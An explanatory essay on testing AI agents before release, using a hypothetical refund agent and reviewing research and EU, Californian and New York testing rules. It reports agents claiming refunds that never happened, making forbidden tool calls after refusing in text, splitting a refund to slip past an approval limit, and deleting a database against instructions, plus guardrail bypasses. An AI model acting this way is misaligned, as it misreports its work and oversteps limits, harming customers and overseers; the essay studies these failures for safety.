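# Testing AI Systems for Consequences and Edge Cases Before Deployment

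## What it means to test consequences and edge cases

Pre-deployment testing means finding out, before an AI system is released, how it behaves and what harm it could do. If a system only answers questions, testers can just read its answers. But many AI systems now also take actions, such as sending email or moving money, and testers have to examine the consequences of those actions in both rare and everyday situations.

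A hypothetical company wants to release an AI agent that handles refunds for online shops. The agent can read customers' messages, look up their orders, write to the order database and make payments. The company expects it to carry out one million tasks a month. Company policy requires human approval for any refund above 500 euros and forbids anyone from deleting customer records. The company must also state the agent's operating conditions, which are the users, tasks, tools and surroundings it is intended for. These might include private customers and one particular payment provider but exclude wholesale orders.

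### The model and the system around it

The refund agent is built around a model, which is the trained network before anyone gives it tools, instructions and permissions. The company probably rents the model from a large developer. An AI system is a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and users. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps, rather than only answering in text.

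For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that definitions were often inconsistent about the boundary between a model and a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface. They also describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material and placed the fault with them, not with the underlying model. The European Commission advises that an agent will typically count as an AI system under the EU's AI Act because it usually has an interface.

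The parts of a system outside the model can greatly change what happens. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran agents in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, and deliberately made some of their requests fail. The agents resent requests and so duplicated actions at a rate of 28%. Li then let every tool accept an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. With the same models, the rate fell to 4%. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared different standing instructions for the same models. The wording changed the share of runs free of forbidden tool calls by 21 percentage points in the least affected of six models and by 57 in the most affected. A developer's safety results for the model alone therefore cover only part of what the refund company is about to release, and the company has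 to test again whenever it rewrites the instructions or swaps a tool.

### What the agent writes and what it does

An output is whatever the system produces, such as a message, while a consequence is a change that its actions make in the world. Suppose a customer's 40-euro kettle arrives broken and an AI agent orders a refund. The payment service doesn't respond in time, so the agent orders the refund again, and both payments go through. The agent then writes a courteous message telling the customer that 40 euros are on their way. That message would pass any check of tone or policy. In Li's experiment, agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

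The reverse happens too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of simulated customer service and found agents announcing refunds that the database had no record of. This "false success" made up 45 to 48% of all failures in the airline and retail tasks, or roughly one run in ten. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, but with only one such setting it is hard to be sure that the checking made the difference. The share also varied widely between models, from 13% to 79% of failures, and the models are about a year old.

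Even a refusal is only an output, and a model that refuses a harmful request in text may still act on it when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) matched harmful requests, once in plain chat and once with tools. Depending on the model, between 10 and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Part of that gap may come from wording, because the versions with tools also named the tools to use. Cartagena and Teixeira found cases in all six of their models where the model declined the request in text but made the forbidden tool call in the same run.

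Consequence testing judges a system by the changes its actions make in the world, or in a stand-in for it, regardless of how the system words its responses. It needs a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether a test run failed and how badly. The grader in τ-bench, a widely used customer-service test, is a simple program. According to *Counsel* (2026), it compares the database at the end of the conversation with a known goal state and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information.

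A correct final state does not prove that the agent acted correctly. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of telephone agents, notes that a database snapshot cannot show whether the agent disclosed protected information along the way or reached the right result through a prohibited action. If the refund agent pays out 700 euros and obtains the human approval an hour later, the records at the end of the day look correct. Li's grader uses a ledger of every action that took effect, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds one of the charges. Testers should also look for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, it is a hazard for an agent to have permission to delete customer records, even if it has never used that permission.

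### Typical cases and edge cases

An edge case is a rare or extreme but possible situation, often an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, in which a system may fail. In the refund agent's typical case, a customer paid in euros, the parcel arrived damaged, and every service is running. In one edge case, the customer has disputed the charge with the bank, the order was in pounds, and the payment service is down. Across a million tasks a month, each of these conditions will occur many times. All three will rarely occur together, but more often than multiplying their frequencies would suggest, because an outage delays refunds and leads impatient customers to dispute the charge.

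If the bank is already returning the money, a refund pays the customer twice. Whether a refund in pounds exceeds the approval limit can depend on the exchange rate. 430 pounds is 498.80 euros at a rate of 1.16 and 503.10 euros at 1.17, so somebody has to decide which day's rate applies.

The outage is the hardest. When a request times out, as *RetryBench* (2026) sets out, it may have failed, it may still be running, or it may have finished without yet being visible. Leading models deal well with the last of these when a look at the records settles it. In Li's tests, six of them duplicated an action in only 0.5% of the episodes where it had gone through and just the confirmation was lost, because they checked before trying again. When the first request was still on its way they also checked, found nothing, sent it again, and produced a duplicate in 56% of episodes. (Li inserted these faults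 deliberately, so the figures are no guide to how often such things happen in ordinary business.)

Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this in general. Suppose the payment request either was lost or is merely slow. In both cases, the agent sees a timeout and then no payment in the records. To guarantee the refund if the request was lost, the agent must eventually send it again. But if the first request is only slow, and its delay is longer than the agent waited, the customer is paid twice. A known upper limit on the delay would help, since the agent could wait that long and then check the records. An idempotency key helps more, because the late request and the repeated one then count as one.

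However, reusing the key can cause a problem when the refund is in a foreign currency. Li's simulated billing service, like the payments company Stripe, rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed. If the exchange rate moves and the refund agent recalculates the euro amount before it retries, the service rejects the request. The agent can then give up, or it can make a new key and risk the double payment that the old key was there to prevent. A tester who tried a foreign currency and an outage in separate tests could miss this problem and pass the agent both times.

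### What carries over from ordinary software testing

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known remark on the limits of testing in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It had 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester could try only a sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's remedy was to examine how the mechanism works inside, and to write programs whose structure allows a convincing demonstration that they are correct. Nobody can yet do this for a large trained network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no programmer wrote.

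Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, trying every one can prove it correct. Parts of the refund system can be tested this way. If the payment tool has a fixed check that blocks any amount above 500 euros without an approval code, a tester can try every amount from one cent to 10,000 euros, a million cases, in very little time. Older methods such as regression testing (rerunning past tests after every change) also remain useful. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) argues for keeping traditional methods wherever they still work.

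They work less well on the model's own decisions. Dijkstra's multiplier had a long but finite list of possible inputs, whereas customers can write anything, in any order and in any mood. Small changes in phrasing can also affect how well a model does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that many models did worse when test instructions were reworded without changing their meaning.

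The same input can also lead to different actions. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models, with the setting that controls randomness at zero where they could set it, and outcomes still varied, partly because of tiny differences in how computers order their arithmetic. They score a task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average this over all tasks to get the agent's score. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in half its runs scores 0, and one that succeeds in four out of five scores only 0.36. A tester can easily find a task that always fails, but a single test has an 80% chance of missing a double payment that happens in one run out of five.

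Testers also have to decide whether an observed behaviour is correct, which software engineers call the oracle problem. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an especially acute form of this problem for agents, because one request may have several acceptable answers, and which ones are acceptable may depend on who is asking. The refund company's two rules are clear, but they don't specify whether two refunds of 300 euros on one order count as one of 600, or whether overwriting a customer's name and address with blanks counts as deleting the record. Somebody at the company has to decide these cases before a grader can judge them. There is also no agreed way to tell when testing is enough. Engineers can at least measure what share of an ordinary program's code their tests have run, but Huo and colleagues find no accepted equivalent for agents, so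 teams rely on their own judgment.

### Governance, benchmarks and monitoring

The two refund rules are a small example of governance, which is the set of laws, standards, company policies and lines of responsibility that determine what a system may do and who answers for it. Governance here also includes the manager who approves large refunds and the law on consumer rights. Testing is needed to check whether the agent obeys the rules, and governance is needed to make someone responsible for acting on the results.

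Pre-deployment testing differs from capability benchmarks, the standard task sets people use to compare models. A benchmark usually yields one success rate, from one run in one fixed setting. That average mixes easy tasks with hard ones. In *VAmoS Bench*, for example, voice agents completed 65.8% of simple calls and 52.2% of complex ones. The average also counts a badly formatted reply the same as a deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In their own customer-service tests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. They also made tools fail at random and found that most models coped well. They caution that their disturbances were only a subset of what agents meet in practice, and Li's slow payment request shows how much a subset can leave out. A company about to release a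 refund agent needs test results that cover its own tools, its own customers and the failures that would harm it most.

Monitoring begins after release. Huo and colleagues' deployment checklist includes acceptance criteria and a full trial in a close copy of the working environment before release, and alerts, regular inspection and customers' reports afterwards. The advantage of monitoring is that it covers real customers and outages, including ones that no tester thought of. But an alert may come only after the second payment has left the account.

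In rough outline, the refund company first lists the consequences its agent could cause and the hazards that could lead to them. It then searches for edge cases, partly with an automated auditor, an AI model that invents test situations, runs them on another model and reports what it finds. It builds a test environment, the simulated or sealed-off setting in which the agent acts during a test. It runs the agent many times to estimate a failure rate, the share of tasks, drawn from stated operating conditions, in which a defined failure occurs. When it judges the results, it considers test awareness, a model's recognition or belief that it is in a test, which may change how it behaves. It compares the results with a release threshold, which is a result set in advance that the agent must meet. It may also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent is safe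 enough for its stated use. If it releases the agent, it keeps monitoring it and uses what it learns in the next round of tests.

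## Why rules and tests need each other

Suppose a customer of the refund company returns a 600-euro washing machine. The agent orders a 600-euro refund, and the payment tool rejects it because it exceeds the 500-euro limit and has no approval code. The agent then sends three payments of 200 euros. The tool accepts them all without anyone's approval because it compares each payment with the limit separately. A tester who had tried the tool with single payments of every amount from one cent to 10,000 euros would have found nothing wrong with it.

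The company had a rule, and it had tested the tool that enforces the rule, but nobody had tested what the agent does when the tool rejects a payment. The argument for combining rules and tests has six premises, three about what rules lack and three about what tests lack:

1. A rule states what a system must not do, but it does not show that the system obeys.
2. The people who write rules cannot foresee every case.
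3. A test can expose a breach before anyone is hurt.
4. A test has no pass mark unless a rule supplies one.
5. A test is not independent of the developer unless a rule makes it so.
6. A test result has no effect on release unless a rule gives it one.

"Rule" here means anything from a company's own policy to a statute. So even if all six premises hold, they don't show that governments have to write the rules. Showing that would require a further argument about whether companies will keep to rules they are free to rewrite.

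### What rules lack

The washing machine example is hypothetical, but real AI systems do break rules. Replit's assistant deleted a database, and Cartagena and Teixeira recorded forbidden tool calls.

Some rules, however, can be checked without testing the system's behaviour. The refund company can enforce its ban on deleting customer records by removing the agent's permission to delete, then confirm this by checking the list of permissions (leaving aside tricks such as overwriting a record with blanks). A ban on building a certain kind of system also needs no behavioural test. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop at all. An inspector enforcing such a ban would look for the project itself and would have no behaviour to test. Premise 1 therefore matters for rules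 that a system remains able to break, such as the 500-euro rule, since an agent that handles refunds has to be able to pay.

Whoever wrote that rule was probably thinking of single large payments. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had the same problem with its own safety policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that matter little can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. The 95% seems to be a figure of speech, but he reports that Anthropic has seen this pattern several times. He adds that a company can revise its own policy, whereas legislation is much harder to change.

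Premise 2 counts less against tests than against rules. Testers can't foresee every case either, but they don't have to think of the split payments in advance. They can give the agent a 600-euro return and a tool that rejects the refund, then see what the agent does. If the three payments appear in the test environment's records, the company has found the breach and no money has moved. The tester still has to think of trying a return above the limit, and the grader has to add up the payments on each order. A grader that compares each payment with 500 euros repeats the tool's mistake and reports a pass.

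### What tests lack

Suppose the company now runs 1,000 simulated returns above 500 euros, and the agent splits the refund in four of them. If 1% of the agent's million monthly tasks are returns of this size, the company should expect about 40 split refunds a month. The test only estimates how many will occur, so the company has to decide how many it will tolerate. It also has to define what counts as splitting, since a customer who returns three 200-euro chairs in three different weeks is owed three payments.

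*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, takes this thought further. Engineers can test a metal rod because it is rated for certain loads and temperatures and can fail to meet that rating. Machine learning models have no such standard, so according to the post, verifying their safety is "meaningless" until one exists. A commenter replied that the rod would be exactly as safe without the standard, although it would be foolish to build it into a car. The commenter's argument is stronger. A test with no pass mark can still turn up the three payments, and anyone at the company can see that something is wrong. But the company cannot call the agent good enough without a standard, and, as the commenter also points out, that standard has to be reasonable.

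Independent testing matters because the team that built the agent may not want to look hard for problems, especially close to launch. Janků recalls the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car seem overcautious compared with competitors.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a less obvious conflict of interest in red teaming, in which testers try to misuse a system or make it fail. A developer that finds its model producing dangerous text can fix the behaviour, so it gains by looking. But suppose the developer builds the most powerful hacking tool it can around its model, and the tool works. It cannot prevent others from doing the same, and it must now admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that hackers can use, so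 it would have been better off not finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead this work, though they warn that outsiders' funding can raise doubts too. A company can hire outsiders without a rule requiring it to, but then it also chooses them, decides what they may see, and can keep their findings to itself.

A company can also ignore what its testers find. If the refund company's testers report the split refunds on a Thursday and the launch is on Monday, a conscientious manager may postpone it, but nothing requires her to. A government can force a company to act on a finding. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), the order followed the discovery that users could bypass the guardrails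 of one of them, Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days before. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers to be sure of complying. If the bypass had been discovered before release, no customer would have lost access.

### From voluntary testing to a power to block

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) describes the company's commitment to release only models that pass its safety tests, but calls this kind of testing insufficient because it relies on decisions by single private companies. Anthropic wanted broadly trusted tests, run by third parties and applied equally to everyone developing the most advanced systems. It proposed a fast automated test that would cover a wide area and err on the side of false alarms, after which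 experts would look more closely at whatever it flagged. The law would require specific tests only where companies had poor incentives to govern themselves and the benefit to public safety outweighed the burden. Anthropic feared that without such a system, a major accident could provoke hasty regulation that was both stifling and ineffective.

In *The Indispensable Shield* (United Nations University, April 2025), the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that testing must become the foundation of trustworthy AI. He wants testers to check for bias, how a system performs under extreme and hostile conditions, how it copes with incomplete or noisy data, and whether people can understand its decisions. He also calls for compliance testing, which checks a system against legal and ethical standards and so requires someone to have written them first. Much of his essay concerns Africa, where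 a model trained on data from other regions may misinterpret dialects or overlook local conditions. For the same reason, passing a test in one country may mean little in another. Marwala offers principles more than evidence, and he doesn't say who should set the pass marks or stop a system that misses them.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so Anthropic concluded that the law should first require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. He thinks the risks are now clear, mainly because of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed about the danger to cybersecurity. He wants governments to regulate the most advanced models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would have to test models above a threshold of computing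 power in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or deter the release of a model with unacceptable risks, but only on those grounds and with protection against political favouritism.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside the essay, gives the details. Evaluators would have to have no financial interest in the developer. They would see its unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. To stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Under one option, the responsible agency would have to cite a listed violation rather than act on its own assessment of the risk. Such violations include a missing report, an evaluator with too little time or access,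 or a finding that the model poses "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Under another option, the agency would have to go to court.

The framework is much more precise about independence than about what counts as passing, because evaluators could disagree widely over what makes a risk significant. The outside review also concerns a risk report that developers publish at least every six months, so as written, a new model could come out between two reviews, whereas an airliner must be certified before it carries passengers. Still, the proposed process is far more orderly than what happened that month. Anthropic released Fable 5 in the same week as the essay, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Within days, the Commerce Department sent a letter containing an order that cited national security and distinguished between users by nationality.

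### What other industries learned

The FAA is one of several possible models. *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) summarises what experts from eight fields, brought together by Microsoft, found about testing as a tool of governance. Civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals all have strict testing before a product enters use. This gives strong assurance, but it takes a lot of resources and adapts slowly. Arrangements are more adaptive in cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where the danger depends on how a system interacts with complex and changing surroundings. There, a test may serve mainly to show where the risks lie, without a bad result automatically leading to enforcement. So premise 6 is too strong if it means that a result is useless unless it can block something.

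In the last episode of Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025), Amanda Craig Deckard, who works on public policy at the company, contrasts drugs with software. Drug regulation puts so much weight on testing before sale that the tests it requires afterwards don't always happen. Manufacturers have less incentive to test once a drug is on the market, and regulators have limited staff and money. Software has had less testing before sale, and she suggests that this may be why the industry developed bug bounties, payments to outsiders who find and report security flaws. She concludes that AI needs testing both before and after release, but she expects limited resources to make it very hard to give the two equal weight.

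The strict regimes often arose in response to well-documented failures, and they rest on decades of detailed technical standards. Amodei wants a comparable gate for AI, which lacks that history, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. That could be a reason to start with an adaptive regime and tighten it later, and Anthropic's framework allows for a lighter start. But Microsoft's experts warned that early choices are hard to undo, so a government that starts with advisory tests may struggle to make them binding.

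The experts on genome editing and nanoscience had a lesson that bears more directly on the refund company. These are general-purpose technologies, like AI, and it is hard to set thresholds for them in the abstract, because the risks become clear only in a particular use. A nanoparticle in a drug and one in a building material need different tests. Likewise, the developer that rents out the model can hardly decide how many split refunds a shop should tolerate. Craig Deckard sees a greater lack of good practice in testing whole systems than in testing models. One attempt to fill it is a pilot project in Singapore that paired companies deploying AI applications with specialist testers. (Microsoft sells AI products and may well prefer flexible rules, though the case studies themselves are by outside experts.)

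### Objections and replies

Testing can be insufficient as a safeguard and still be necessary, and most of the objections to it show only that it is insufficient.

Testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs an AI agent might receive, but they can learn a good deal about how often it fails if they draw their cases from its real operating conditions. Pollsters also question a tiny share of voters, and their accuracy depends far more on how many people they ask and how they choose them than on the share of the electorate they reach. Somani (2026), in *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary — But Still Not Enough*, an opinion piece for business leaders, argues that companies get false assurance from running 10,000 test cases instead of 1,000, because the possible inputs are infinite and any set of tests is "a rounding error". This overstates the problem, although testing works less well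 for very rare failures and for customers who deliberately search for an input that nobody tried.

Somani's example is Robodebt, an automated Australian system for recovering welfare payments. It had passed review and handled hundreds of thousands of cases, but it produced false debt notices because it averaged people's income over time in an invalid way. One well-chosen test might have exposed the flaw. If someone works for half the year and is unemployed for the other half, averaging makes it look as though they earned a modest income all year and were entitled to less welfare. A tester could have compared that average with the person's actual payslips.

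Janků's evidence is harder to answer. Users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its public release, despite thorough testing. Researchers have also removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on a few examples) for as little as $200. Someone could also steal a dangerous model before its release, and no decision about release prevents that. So passing a test doesn't prove that a system is safe, and the result may no longer apply once somebody changes the system. A failed test is still just as useful, though, because three unapproved payments are a breach however many other inputs remain untried.

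False assurance does more damage if people drop their other precautions after a pass, and the neglected follow-up tests in the drug industry suggest that this can happen. If the refund company stops reviewing payments because its agent passed, it could end up worse off than if it had never tested. To guard against this, the company can state in advance what a pass permits and which checks continue regardless.

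Narayanan and Kapoor argue that examining a model cannot establish that it is safe. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with only the page behind the link being malicious. A model that writes the email has no access to that page, so it could avoid helping criminals only by refusing to write any emails. The split refund is similar, because a payment of 200 euros looks suspicious only when compared with the other payments on the order.

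This is a strong argument against relying only on tests of the model. It also supports testing the whole system under its operating conditions, as the refund company should. Narayanan and Kapoor restrict their claim mainly to misuse and say that it applies less strongly to accidents. They still want red teaming to give early warning of what attackers can do, so that others can prepare defences. They also allow exceptions such as sexual abuse images of children, which the model itself should refuse to produce because they are harmful in any context. A short reply from the same year, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that deciding which takes skill.

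Their later work also leaves room for testing. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with forecasters who expect far faster change than they do. Both sides agreed that evaluations often miss misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what people want from the system, and that independent auditors should regularly evaluate AI systems during and at the end of training. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called for a broad range of defences, with society's resilience at the centre. Anthropic's framework partly answers the objection about context, since its evaluators would judge models as deployed, with their safeguards active.

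Another objection is that people have to assess what agents do while they work, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They point out that developers build agents to find their own way through a task, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. Thorough testing of long tasks also costs more than most companies can afford.

That shows that testing cannot be enough, but most of their paper is about why human oversight is unreliable too. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. The more an automated system does by itself, the more its overseers lose the skill and awareness they need when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. If 1% of the refund agent's tasks need approval, a reviewer would have 10,000 to check each month, or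 500 every working day. At a minute each, a day's approvals would take one person more than eight hours. The reviewer would never see the split refund, because no single payment exceeds the limit.

One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues propose is to use canaries, which are errors that a company plants on purpose to see whether the overseer catches them. The refund company could slip in a 700-euro refund request for a 70-euro order. Canaries test the person overseeing the system, so oversight doesn't replace testing, and a company that wants to rely on oversight has to test it too.

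Mandatory tests may also favour large firms, which can more easily afford them. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that tests which are accurate but hard to run would favour large firms, and that easy but inaccurate tests would achieve nothing. Its 2026 framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend over a billion on AI research. The refund company would be exempt, and split refunds aren't among the framework's four risks. Smaller firms could also use standardised tests developed by others, as Craig Deckard suggests. The objection is a good reason to design a mandate carefully, but a small firm's agent can still pay a customer twice, so the firm's own policy has to require a test for that if the law doesn't.

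Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program cannot do a certain thing whatever its input, are the one alternative that can make a particular test unnecessary. Somani compares them with the programming language Rust, which prevents whole classes of memory errors that programmers used to test for. The refund company could make its payment tool keep a running total for each order and reject any payment that would take the unapproved total above 500 euros. Testing every case would be impractical, since there are 125 trillion possible sequences of just three payments between one cent and 500 euros. But a short proof covers sequences of any length. The unapproved total starts at zero, and the tool rejects any payment that would take it above 500 euros, so it can never exceed that limit.

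However, the proof assumes that the tool handles one request at a time. Suppose it has paid 200 euros and two more requests for 200 arrive together. If it checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to 400, so both go through and the customer receives 600 euros. The company can fix this and prove that the fix works, but the guarantee still covers only payments made through this tool on a single order. The agent could still grant the 600 euros as store credit, or book part of the refund under another order number. Somani himself says that formal methods show only what is impossible within a defined boundary. The company has to test the agent to find out what it does outside that boundary. It might never have thought of a running total if a test had not turned up the three payments.

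## What governments require to be tested before release

A company that releases an AI system in December 2026 faces few compulsory tests unless it develops one of the world's most powerful models. The European Union has adopted a broader testing requirement for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, but has postponed it until the end of 2027. California requires the largest developers to publish how they test and what they find, and New York will do the same from January. The US federal government, Britain and Singapore rely mostly on cooperation.

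| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who tests | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually the provider | No sale until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The Commission can restrict or recall the model |
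| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | The developer | Whatever the developer's own published framework provides |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | The developer | As in California |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Federal agencies | Early government access, but no power to block |
| UK policy | Voluntary | The AI Security Institute | Nothing fixed |
| Singapore's guidance on agents | Voluntary | The company deploying the agent | Nothing fixed |

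No rule in the table sets a test that has a pass mark, is independent of the developer and also affects release, and none contains a pass mark that a developer could look up.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Many of these are used in fields that the act lists, such as hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, welfare and policing. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts. The duties mainly bind the provider, the company that puts the system on the EU market under its own name. The duties apply wherever the provider is based, according to the marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

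Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Setting the thresholds before testing stops a provider from adjusting them to accept a disappointing result.

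Suppose Article 9 applied to the refund agent, which split the refund in four of 1,000 simulated returns above the approval limit. The agent would fail with a threshold of one in 10,000 but pass with one in 100, and Article 9 contains no number that rules out the looser threshold. An inspector could object that one in 100 is far too lax for an agent that makes payments, but neither side could point to an agreed figure.

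European standards bodies are supposed to fill such gaps, but they are late. In July 2026 the EU amended the act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament gives the new compliance dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The act largely exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly. A provider that launches a hiring tool now may therefore avoid Article 9 until it makes such a change.

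Article 9 requires testing to confirm that a system meets the other requirements in the same part of the act, though it doesn't mention edge cases. One of these requirements, in Article 15, is that a high-risk system should be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. A payment service that times out fits that description, so a provider that ran all its tests with every service working would have trouble showing that it had complied.

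The duty covers only risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable, so it is less clear how far the provider has to search. Before anyone had seen the refund agent split a payment, its maker could have argued that the behavior was not reasonably foreseeable. The maker could not argue this after the first case, because Article 9 also requires providers to use what they learn from monitoring after release.

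For most stand-alone systems, the provider itself checks that it has complied, so usually no one else sees the test results before release. The provider must keep technical documentation that includes dated and signed test reports, and national authorities can ask to see them. If the authorities find a breach, they can order the provider to fix or withdraw the system. Fines run up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

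### The most powerful models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that the refund company rents. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The article on fines began to apply a year later.

The testing duty covers models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries this risk. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (red teaming).

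The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it meets the law. Signatories agree to assess at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

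A signatory to the code writes down in advance what level of each risk it will accept. It then evaluates the model, and if the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It also reports its reasoning and results to the EU's AI Office around the time of release. The code also requires qualified outside evaluators, with two main exceptions. A developer can do without them if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for suitable evaluators and found none.

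This is the most demanding compulsory scheme in the table. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, and can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It does not, however, approve models before release. Each developer also draws its own line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, so two of them could get the same result on the same test and reach opposite decisions, both within the code. (Companies' own release thresholds differ in just this way.)

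### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

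The law holds developers to their own frameworks rather than prescribing tests itself, and the state's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation. If a framework commits the developer to postponing any model that fails a certain test, releasing such a model breaks the law. If the developer has only promised to "take results into account", almost any decision complies. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

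For this reason, a lot depends on how much detail California expects. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list this among the choices that will shape SB 53's effect for years, along with which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. They write that lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but that people may be harmed while lawmakers wait for evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

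Whether SB 53 provides for that verification is doubtful. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is right about the text, which gives officials reports to read but no right to run the tests again. Singer and colleagues don't deny the weakness, since they write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models. (Two members of the writing group have since moved to organisations with a direct stake in the law, one to the California office that receives incident reports and one to Anthropic.)

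Singer and colleagues also credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Disclosure duties much like California's replaced that ban during negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, so a bad test result does not automatically affect release in New York either. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. New York also has a new office in its financial regulator to oversee the law.

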